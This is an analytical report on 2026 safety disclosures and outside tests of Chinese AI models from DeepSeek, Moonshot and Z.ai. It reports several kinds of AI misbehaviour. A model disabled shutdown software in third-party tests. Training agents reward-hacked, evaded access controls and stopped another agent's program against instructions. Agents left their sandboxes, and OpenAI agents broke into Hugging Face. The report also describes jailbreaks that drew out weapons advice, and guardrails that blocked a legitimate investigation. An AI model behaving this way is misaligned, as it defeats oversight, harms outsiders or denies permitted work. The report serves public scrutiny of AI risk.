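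They acknowledge that "no single mechanism can prevent all agent misbehavior and system failures" and that access controls are no general defence against destructive behaviour. They describe incidents but publish neither the rates at which these occurred nor any measurements of how well the controls work. Their experiments cover speed, memory and processor use, and they explicitly exclude the platform's integration with training, which includes these controls, from the evaluation.

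DeepSeek nevertheless makes these agents responsible for building many of the environments in which other agents train, because people could not make enough by hand. The company checks their work, gives them separate accounts and clears out leftover material so that answers don't leak.

DeepSeek gives customers similar advice. According to Mint, it recommends restricting agents' permissions, isolating complex tasks and requiring human approval for significant operations. DeepSeek does the first two in training, but it probably can't have humans approve operations across 3 million sandboxes a day. Customers therefore have to supply that check.

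In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017, a version that DeepSeek released that month. The Straits Times reported in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* that, after a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. In a long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere. Fangcun found it safer than earlier V4 models in several respects, including blackmail scenarios, but cautioned that it often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. DeepSeek did not immediately comment.

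### Reward hacking in the technical papers

Much of the misbehaviour the DSec paper describes is reward hacking, in which a model pursues its score instead of the task the score is supposed to measure. In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the game's points. The agent learned to beat human scores by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets, without finishing the race.

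DeepSeek had discussed the problem in the R1 paper, but as an obstacle to better training. A simple rule can check a mathematical answer, but another model has to judge an essay, and R1 might learn to get high scores from that model without writing well. Guo and colleagues therefore limited training with the judging model to a few hundred steps. An agent that learned to exploit its grader could do more harm than a chatbot because it has tools and network access.

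In October 2026 Alex Colville, by then an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed what Chinese developers' technical papers had disclosed about this. Colville found that all of the developers were struggling with it, as OpenAI and Anthropic are, but that some disclosed more than others.

Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in June that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched" but an inevitable result of training hard towards an imperfect goal. In September another Alibaba paper compared Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave its sandbox to find answers. The researchers did not measure whether any attempt succeeded. Alibaba has an obvious interest in the ranking, though it also reported that Qwen3.8 tried to leave its sandbox.

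DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi, a phone maker that also trains language models, all reported agents that used their network access to look for answers outside the test. Colville judged DeepSeek the most forthcoming with details, because it also described attempts to get past controls and failures of its internal systems. Moonshot wrote about crashes during training but not about agents leaving the sandbox to find answers.

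MiniMax was the least transparent. In posts about its M2 and M3 models, it discussed reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in chatbots meant to seem realistic, but did not say whether its agents had tried to leave their sandboxes. That information matters most to outsiders, because an agent outside its sandbox can reach other people's computers, while a false proof wastes a mathematician's time.

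This does not show that DeepSeek's agents behave worst, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more to report. Colville found no Chinese paper describing an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or harmed an outsider's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they hacked into Hugging Face. No outside evaluator had produced evidence of such a case either. But Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public, so the absence of a published case is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

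### An engineering fault or a danger to the public

Journalists differed in how they read the DSec paper. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发新论文！让智能体干活得解决“开工”难题*, singled out the pages on misbehaviour as interesting but wrote mostly about the cost and speed of running so many agents. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (联合早报) put "loss-of-control risk" (失控风险) in its headline, *DeepSeek披露智能体训练平台 提升效率并降低失控风险*. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times), took the word "untrustworthy" as a blunt warning and as evidence that Chinese companies know their agents could become dangerous.

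The first reading is closest to what Huang and colleagues wrote. They name two broad risks, both to DeepSeek's own work: cheating spoils the results of training and testing, and damage to a machine disrupts whatever else is running on it. They propose to restrict the agent, watch it and fix the holes, as an engineer would with any unreliable program.

Thorbecke still has a point, because the same behaviour could hurt people outside the company. If an agent will work around access controls to raise its score in training, a customer can't safely assume that it will respect those on an office network. The authors also concede that checking an agent's final output can't reliably show whether it did the task as intended, and that would apply to safety tests as much as to programming exercises.

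DeepSeek has described dangers to the public elsewhere, in its advice to customers and in the R1 paper's passages on explosives and retraining. So it has treated its models' behaviour as both an engineering problem and a public risk, but mostly in separate documents. Neither paper includes a rule about which findings would stop a release. DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash nine days before it submitted the DSec paper. Less than a month after the paper came out, it released the updated version that Fangcun tested.

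Liang seemed to reject such a rule. According to Russian accounts quoted in АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, he told investors in July that open source was an unshakeable principle and that DeepSeek would openly release even its most powerful models.

### The release policy of December 2026

DeepSeek changed this position in its policy of 3 December 2026, which it published as a 12-page summary. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) lists four areas that the company will assess: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek will compare a new model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed models. The result decides what it must do before it publishes the weights:

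- **L1**, weaker than the strongest open model: DeepSeek can publish under its standard procedures.
- **L2**, at least equal to the strongest open model but below the leading closed ones: it must analyse the model against its red lines, reduce the risks, consider a staged release and obtain approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3**, equal to or better than the leading closed models: it can publish only if the analysis documents a margin of safety below the red lines.

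A model may be ordinary overall and still reach L3 in one area. DeepSeek will also test every model it considers releasing for download without the filters it uses on its own service. This requirement follows from the R1 results, in which the filter cut unsafe answers to jailbreaks from 86% to 4%. DeepSeek published that comparison in 2025, months after releasing the model for download, and now has to run the unfiltered test before release.

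ChinaTechNews reported that the ethics committee has at least seven members and that the staff who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. Future model cards, the documents that accompany each model, will state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish. The company has not promised to release the full analyses behind an L3 decision. It also sets no numerical limits, and Actualno quoted DeepSeek's admission that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. Outsiders will therefore know that DeepSeek found a margin of safety, but they will not be able to check its size.

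The comparison with existing models is a form of marginal-risk reasoning, which considers only the danger a release adds. The approach has some merit, because withholding a model protects few people if they can already download a stronger one. But the standard changes whenever any company publishes a more dangerous open model, so DeepSeek's next model could drop from L2 to L1 without being any safer. If several developers reasoned this way, each could match the others' increasingly dangerous releases, and the red-line analysis would apply only to the first developer to reach each new level of danger.

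It is also unclear whether DeepSeek would count the conduct in the DSec paper as loss of control. ChinaTechNews gives self-replication and self-improvement as examples of what DeepSeek means by the term. An agent that evades access controls to get a better score has done neither, although it has defied its operators. DeepSeek could reasonably include such behaviour when it assesses a model, but the published accounts of its policy do not show that it is required to.

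Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) pointed out that the policy does not close any particular model. DeepSeek still describes itself as committed to open weights, but it has given up the unconditional promise that Liang reportedly made in July. The two papers disclosed risks that DeepSeek had already taken or was managing internally, whereas the policy sets conditions for DeepSeek's next release.

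## Moonshot AI: Kimi K3 and the outside safety tests

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 without conditions, five months before DeepSeek set conditions for its own releases. Moonshot launched the model, which is larger than DeepSeek's, on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and Moonshot says only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI beat it overall. Two governments and several private groups tested it for danger within weeks, which gave outsiders more information about its risks than Moonshot had provided.

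### What Moonshot published

The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), covers coding, chip design, video editing and prices, but has no section on safety. The closest it comes is a short list of limitations, which includes "excessive proactiveness". Moonshot explained that it had trained K3 mainly for long, difficult tasks, so the model may make unexpected decisions when a user's instructions are unclear. Moonshot treated this as a reliability problem for customers to manage, and advised those who need an agent to stay within firm limits to write those limits into its instructions.

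Anyone could use K3 through Moonshot's website, apps and API from the first day, and the weights came out eleven days later. This was not a staged release, in which selected users get access first while testing continues. Moonshot said it needed the eleven days to settle technical details with the companies that would host K3 and the volunteers who maintain the software for running it. Z.ai, by contrast, gave safety as its reason when it later delayed the weights of GLM-5.3.

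In the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot says it released the weights to help research and "accelerate the broader deployment and adoption of frontier intelligence", but it does not weigh these benefits against any danger. Moonshot also had a practical reason to let others run the model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. The licence protects Moonshot's income. Willison (2026) noted that a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot.

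Moonshot did test K3 for one serious risk, its hacking ability. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* summarises the test, which appears in the technical report. In the first part, K3 searched for flaws in dozens of widely used products, including operating systems and databases. Human reviewers confirmed about 70% of the findings they examined, including 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the second part, K3 had to write a complete working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break into a system. It succeeded in 14 of 36 tasks, compared with 8 for GLM-5.2.

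Moonshot called these results a lower bound on what K3 can do and promised to repeat the evaluation at each major update. K3's real ability may therefore be higher, which is a reason for caution, yet Moonshot published the weights. Neurohive's summary mentions no score that would have stopped the release and no tests for biological weapons or loss of control.

### What the government testers found

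Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted on launch day that outsiders could not inspect or modify K3 before 27 July. They could still send it tasks, and four days before the weights were released, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on its hacking ability in a joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

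The first test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages inside Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model at hacking, scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They cautioned that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

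K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Moonshot left Anthropic's and OpenAI's models out of its own hacking tests because they refused the tasks. For a criminal with an ordinary account, K3 was therefore closer to the American models than it was in the testers' scores, and may have been more useful.

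K3 was better at hacking than any model people could already download, so its marginal risk was also higher than a comparison with closed models implies. Under DeepSeek's December policy, such a model would be at L2 and need the ethics committee's approval, but Moonshot announced no comparable step.

After Moonshot released K3's weights, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, examined a copy running outside Moonshot's service. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 did well on short technical tasks and was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

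### The open door in Frontier Security's test

On 6 August the American start-up Frontier Security announced that K3 had escaped from a sandbox, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. Frontier was using the sandbox, which the British institute had developed, to test K3 for defensive security work. K3 was supposed to solve the problems without outside help, but *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that it reached the public internet and the code-sharing site GitHub.

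A configuration error allowed K3 to leave its testing environment. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reported that K3 did not need a previously unknown flaw to get out, and cited Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, as saying that it had performed no complex exploit. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) reported that K3 did not try to hack anything once it was online, though this may be weak evidence of restraint, since the answers to the test were freely available there.

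Ticong described a dispute over whether to blame the model or the people who set up the test, but both contributed. The test shows that K3 will use an open route to the answers, but it can't show whether K3 would get out of a properly closed sandbox. The result is still useful because office networks have configuration errors too. It also fits DeepSeek's account of its own agents looking for answers in places they were not supposed to use.

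Semafor reported that cybersecurity researchers told Wired K3 has fewer guardrails against cheating than the American models because it is open. One incident is weak evidence for that comparison, especially since models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also left their test environments through an error. Engadget attributed that error to Irregular, the firm running those tests. A clear instruction might have kept K3 inside its test environment, just as one nearly ended the shutdown sabotage in Fangcun's test of a DeepSeek model. Moonshot's launch post recommends explicit limits for a similar reason.

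### Mindgard's jailbreaks and Moonshot's review

The more serious criticism came from Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems. In July its researchers found that they could bypass the safety limits of two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, by talking to them. Vallance (2026) reported for the BBC on 29 September, in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, that the models then told the researchers how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that the jailbroken models would discuss any topic and volunteer other harmful ideas.

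Mindgard counted it as a failure when a model discussed subjects its guardrails should have blocked. The press coverage doesn't include the number of trials or a success rate, and it is unclear whether a specialist checked that the advice would work. The finding shows that the safeguards can fail badly, but not how often they fail or how much the answers would help someone trying to build a weapon. DeepSeek, by contrast, published success rates for the jailbreaks it tried on R1.

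Mindgard also said that K2.6 could let hackers run code on Moonshot's own computers and connect from there to the internet, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. Moonshot can fix this weakness on its own servers.

Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard. It welcomed outside input as "a key pillar for building better and safer AI". Ynet reported that Moonshot did not reject the findings but criticised Mindgard for making them public. Garraghan replied that Mindgard had informed Moonshot on 27 July and had withheld the main details of its method.

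That was the day Moonshot published K3's weights. The warning may have arrived too late to affect the release, and nothing public shows who at the company read it or when. The timing also weakens Moonshot's complaint about publicity. Security researchers usually delay disclosing a flaw so that the maker can fix it before criminals find out. Mindgard waited two months, which was enough time to fix the hosted service, but Moonshot could not have fixed the copies that others had downloaded, however long Mindgard waited.

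Moonshot appears not to have published the results of its review. Outsiders do not know whether it reproduced the jailbreak, whether the same method works on the downloadable K3, or which safeguards it changed.

### Dai Jiarun's case against blaming openness

Soon after K3's release, Dai Jiarun, an assistant professor at Fudan University and a co-founder of the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, argued that the debate should focus less on openness and more on what a model can do, what it costs to run and what it has access to. "Openness is not the fundamental aspect of AI risk," Dai said in the South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China's AI labs reveals* (2026). Dai noted that a large open model still needs expensive computers, and that criminals can misuse a powerful closed model through its API.

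Closed models can be misused too. Vallance noted that Anthropic had recently found people using one of its models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Dai is right that capability comes first, because making a model free to download doesn't make it more dangerous if it can't provide useful information about weapons.

The cost of running K3 offers limited protection against misuse. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips, which few criminals own, but they can rent access from someone who does. Willison counted seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price. These companies don't necessarily apply Moonshot's safeguards. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent audit, tested K3 both through Moonshot's service, with its filter on, and through another host with no such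 filter. Cost still limits who can retrain K3 to remove its refusals.

The main reply to Dai is that releasing a model's weights removes most of the ways to correct a mistake about a dangerous ability, even if it doesn't create the ability. Anthropic could disrupt the misuse it found because the users were on its servers. Once copies of the weights have spread, a developer has less power to disrupt misuse or update its safeguards, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* explained. Developers of open models therefore need to test more thoroughly before release than developers of closed ones. Dai's own laboratory is building facilities for outside evaluation, which would help with that.

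They may not have long to prepare. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) relayed the British institute's estimate that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot discussed risk differently when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. According to The Indian Express, the company said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking and set itself a rule that it would try not to publish open weights that advanced "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

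During development, Moonshot noticed that hacking material had entered two stages of training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. These were mid-training, when the model trains on further selected text, and reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks for a score. Moonshot removed the material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. Removing the material suits an open model better than adding a filter, because a skill the model never learned is missing from every copy. Someone could still teach a copy the skill, but that takes data, expertise and computing power.

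The precautions had a modest effect. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without them. It was still better at hacking than K3, Moonshot's previous open model, The Indian Express reported.

The rule is also permissive. The "absolute frontier" presumably includes the best closed models, so Moonshot could keep its word while publishing an open model that equals them but lacks their safeguards. DeepSeek's policy is stricter, since equalling the leading closed models is enough to put a model at L3. For Moonshot, matching those models is no longer a remote possibility. Willison reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on one independent index of general ability, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

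Moonshot also added a security argument for openness that was not in its July abstract. It said open models let more organisations inspect and protect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. K3's discovery of 16 previously unknown flaws gives this some support, though an attacker could have used the same ability.

Mindgard probably did not prompt the change. Moonshot must have removed the data some time before it announced the model, and the BBC's report came out less than four weeks before the announcement. The precautions also deal with hacking, the subject of the British and American tests in July, whereas Mindgard's most alarming result was about weapons and assassination. Beijing may also have had some influence. A week earlier, it had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities.

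In July Moonshot measured K3's hacking ability and released the model anyway. By October it was willing to reduce that ability for safety and to publish by how much. Press accounts of K3.1 Pro describe no similar step for biological weapons, although Moonshot had known about Mindgard's finding for almost three months.

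## Z.ai: the GLM-5.3 weights delayed on safety grounds

On 14 August 2026, less than three weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Z.ai wrote in the model card for *GLM-5.3* that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" during training. The Standard reported that Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying the release of open weights on safety grounds.

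Z.ai had taken no such precaution in June, when it announced GLM-5.2 and published the weights on the same day. Security researchers were already uneasy about that model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent and cost about half as much to run. In July CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. But GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak or hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

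GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. All of the improvement came from post-training, the scored practice that follows a model's initial training on text. Z.ai calls the new hacking ability "emergent", but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai deliberately added training tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. It had not planned for the model to also become so much better at exploiting them.

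### Access in stages

Z.ai divided users into tiers. Selected security partners could try the model in controlled environments, and the company promised to widen this group "through a consistent and responsible process". It reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme. Everyone else could download the weights after Z.ai finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards.

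The delay applied only to downloads. Z.ai was already selling access to the model through its API and subscriptions starting at $18 a month. It screened risky requests from those customers and monitored the model's work. It had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks while still helping people fix bugs, teach security or carry out authorised tests.

The trained refusals are the only one of these safeguards that Z.ai released with the weights. Anyone who gets past them in a downloaded copy can use the functions that Z.ai reserved for verified users through its trusted-access tier. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement on X that it could not control how people modified or used the public weights, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported.

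Reports disagree about when the delay ended. The date of 28 August is simply two weeks after the announcement. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article by an Italian IT company that checked the Hugging Face listing, gives 25 August. Z.ai's own release notes, *New Released* (2026), date the model to 18 August and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, to 26 August, but have no entry for the larger model's weights. The evidence for 25 August is stronger, but DeepLearning.AI's article, published after Flash was released, still described the larger model's weights as due. Z.ai may have created the Hugging Face page on the 25th and made it public slightly later.

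The delay therefore lasted between eleven days and two weeks, about as long as Moonshot had waited with K3.

Z.ai also replaced GLM-5.2's MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Under the new licence, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $10 billion over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition could make a very large cloud provider more careful, but it exempts nearly every other host and criminals would ignore it.

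Z.ai published Flash under the ordinary MIT licence, which has no such condition. People had already used the model on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who made it. By 2 September, noze counted about 441,000 downloads of Flash and 94,000 of the larger model, which had Z.ai's most visible precautions.

### What the hacking scores measure

Z.ai supported its warning with scores from several benchmarks. It compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without cybersecurity safeguards, which only vetted organisations can use. (The model card puts Anthropic's scores under Fable 5, but Z.ai's release notes and press reports refer to Mythos 5.)

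| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours | 29 | 36 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

CyberGym comes from the University of California, Berkeley, and contains 1,507 tasks built from real flaws in 188 software projects. The model must write an input that triggers a known flaw and makes the program fail. An earlier article on the announcement, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), pointed out that this is a different skill from discovering an unknown flaw. The result also depends heavily on how much the testers tell the model. In the benchmark's original paper, GPT-4.1 succeeded in about 3% of tasks with the least information and 17% with the most. Z.ai's model card doesn't say how much information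 GLM-5.3 received.

ExploitBench tests how far a model can get towards taking control of a program when given a flaw in it. It uses the 41 Chrome flaws on which the British and American governments tested K3, and gives credit for up to 16 steps on each, starting with a simple crash. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% is the average share of those steps it completed, not the share of flaws it used to break into Chrome.

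ExploitGym counts completed attacks across 869 tasks. Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's speed, so they are not ordinary hours. It ran the test itself only on GLM-5.3, K3 and one Alibaba model. The figures for Mythos 5 come from elsewhere, which makes the comparison less exact than it appears.

Z.ai highlighted GLM-5.3's narrow lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but every model in its table, including GLM-5.2, scored between 77% and 85% on that test. The exploitation tests separate the models much more clearly, with GLM-5.3 far ahead of K3 and well behind Mythos 5. These results are a better reason for delaying the weights, because an attacker needs a working exploit and not just a crash.

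Memorization may also have helped with the CyberGym score. Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws in open-source code. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reported that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. CyberGym's flaws became public between 2017 and April 2025, so a model could well have seen some of them, or their fixes, in training.

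### The public ledger and its removal

Z.ai also offered evidence from real software. On the day of the announcement, it opened a website, the Security Disclosure Ledger, reporting that its models had helped find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The oldest dated from 1981, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*. Z.ai said experts had reviewed the findings and removed duplicates, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

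Four days after the announcement, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the flaws. It withheld the other 2,383 while it notified the projects. This was sensible, because attackers can use a published flaw until someone repairs it, but it meant that outsiders had to take about 98% of the flaws on trust. Z.ai was also inconsistent about how serious the flaws were. The ledger rated 1,097 of them "critical" or "high", while the release notes described the same number as "medium- and high-severity".

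Human specialists did much of the work. The company Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 of the findings (56%), and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities contributed several hundred more. The total shows what security teams could find with Z.ai's models, but it doesn't show what GLM-5.3 could find by itself.

Z.ai later took the ledger down. Colville reported in October that the company now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Chinese rules govern how researchers and companies disclose software flaws, and Colville took the change as a sign that even a laboratory willing to share information depends on the government's permission. Colville cites no order to remove the site, and Z.ai's reason is unclear. Z.ai had said the ledger listed only vulnerabilities that were already public, so a need to hide unrepaired flaws does not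 obviously explain the decision. Outsiders have lost the simplest way to check how many of the 2,383 withheld findings Z.ai eventually disclosed.

### The assessments by CAISI and Anthropic

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The comparison included some American models that only vetted users can get, so the practical gap was smaller for a hacker without that access.

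Twelve days later Anthropic published its own tests of the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference could easily be chance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reported that in an internal Anthropic test of taking control of programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos in 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded.

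GLM-5.3 looks closer to Anthropic's best in Anthropic's figures than in Z.ai's own, which put it almost 24 points behind on ExploitBench. Z.ai made a harder comparison, using Mythos 5, which is newer than the Mythos Preview model Anthropic used. Z.ai's score also gives credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only finished exploits. The results are reasonably consistent. In August, GLM-5.3 was roughly as good at this task as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April, and CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag implies much the same.

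The attacks also took little money or human effort. In one experiment, a researcher gave the smaller Flash model public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit. Anthropic said this took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of the researcher's and $20.40 in API charges. In another experiment, GLM-5.3 worked for a day with less than an hour of human attention. It found previously unknown flaws in a browser and turned them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported those flaws to the browser's maintainer.

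GLM-5.3 refused when Anthropic's researchers made a malicious request openly. They then tried three simple ways of getting past its safeguards, which worked in 64%, 92% and 100% of simulated tests. None worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Only the method with the 100% rate required altering the weights, which outsiders can't do to Claude. Several developers had published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release. The method with the 64% rate was a change in wording, so a closed model with equally weak refusals would have failed in the same way.

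Fasano and colleagues concluded that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Anthropic's description is fair when the user is a determined attacker, but too harsh for what an ordinary user encounters. The unaltered model refused more than 90% of requests on two of the three sets of harmful questions for which Kumari gives results. After researchers altered the weights, the refusal rates on those two sets fell to about 3% and 2%.

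Anthropic had business reasons to publicise these findings. It competes with Z.ai, sells closed models and was considering a stock market listing at the time. It also wants governments to test models like GLM-5.3 independently. Tom's Hardware found the result for the altered model unsurprising, since people often remove refusals from open models.

Independent tests by CAISI and Irregular nevertheless support Anthropic's findings about capability. In The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar assessment. The exact bypass rates come only from Anthropic, though Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of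 the offensive tasks it was given.

### The case for giving defenders the weights

Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. It argued that a few companies with closed models should not control the best security tools, and that open-source developers and small security teams need them too. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote on X. It launched Open Source Shield, a programme to audit selected open-source projects, give their maintainers access to a model for defensive work and add code-auditing functions to its programming product, ZCode.

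Wagner likened this to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, so restricted access can help defenders. But Anthropic decides who joins, and a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may never be invited.

Z.ai's best example was a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Z.ai's table. The agents escaped their sandbox through an internal tool for installing software, which had internet access, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems to complete their task. When Hugging Face investigated, the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help, according to Axios, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face made the break-in public before OpenAI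 published its own account.

This is good evidence that strict safeguards can hurt the people they should protect. An investigator has to examine an attacker's code and reconstruct what it did, which a filter may be unable to distinguish from planning an attack. It is weaker evidence for publishing GLM-5.3, because Hugging Face managed with the older model. A closed model with its safeguards relaxed for verified defenders could also have worked, if Hugging Face had obtained access beforehand. Hugging Face also depends on open models for its business.

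Some defenders need the weights. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that an organisation may be unable to send its source code, logs or vulnerability reports to an outside company. A downloaded model lets it keep them in-house, although it must then do its own monitoring and testing. A trusted-access programme that runs on the developer's servers cannot meet this need.

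Attackers value privacy just as much. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that criminals gain most from models they can run themselves. Saxe described hackers supervising teams of agents that break into a network, stay there and spread through it. If the hackers ran their own copy of the model, no provider would see this and close their account. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI's closed models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

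Defenders also have more checking to do than attackers. In CyberGym's search for new flaws, agents produced 759 crashes, which people narrowed down to nine confirmed vulnerabilities. A small security team with GLM-5.3 will get many more reports but no more staff to read them. Attackers can stop once they find one flaw that they can exploit, while defenders have to find that flaw, repair it and persuade users to install the update.

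Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argued that keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should focus on securing their own systems and those of private companies. If so, the time before a capable model becomes public is valuable because defenders can use it to prepare.

### What a two-week delay can achieve

Two weeks is enough time to improve a model's refusals, the only safeguard Z.ai could release with the weights, and Z.ai may have done so. The model card gives scores for coding and hacking but no results from the security assessment, so outsiders can't compare the model before and after. A month later, a change of wording still got past the refusals in 64% of Anthropic's tests. Z.ai either missed this weakness or knew about it and released the model anyway.

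Two weeks is far too short for defenders to repair thousands of flaws. Four days into the delay, Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of its 2,436 findings, and volunteers maintain many open-source projects. Glasswing's members had about four months between the announcements of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. If Chinese open models trail the American frontier by about four months, as CAISI estimated, a two-week delay adds little more than a tenth to the time available for repairs.

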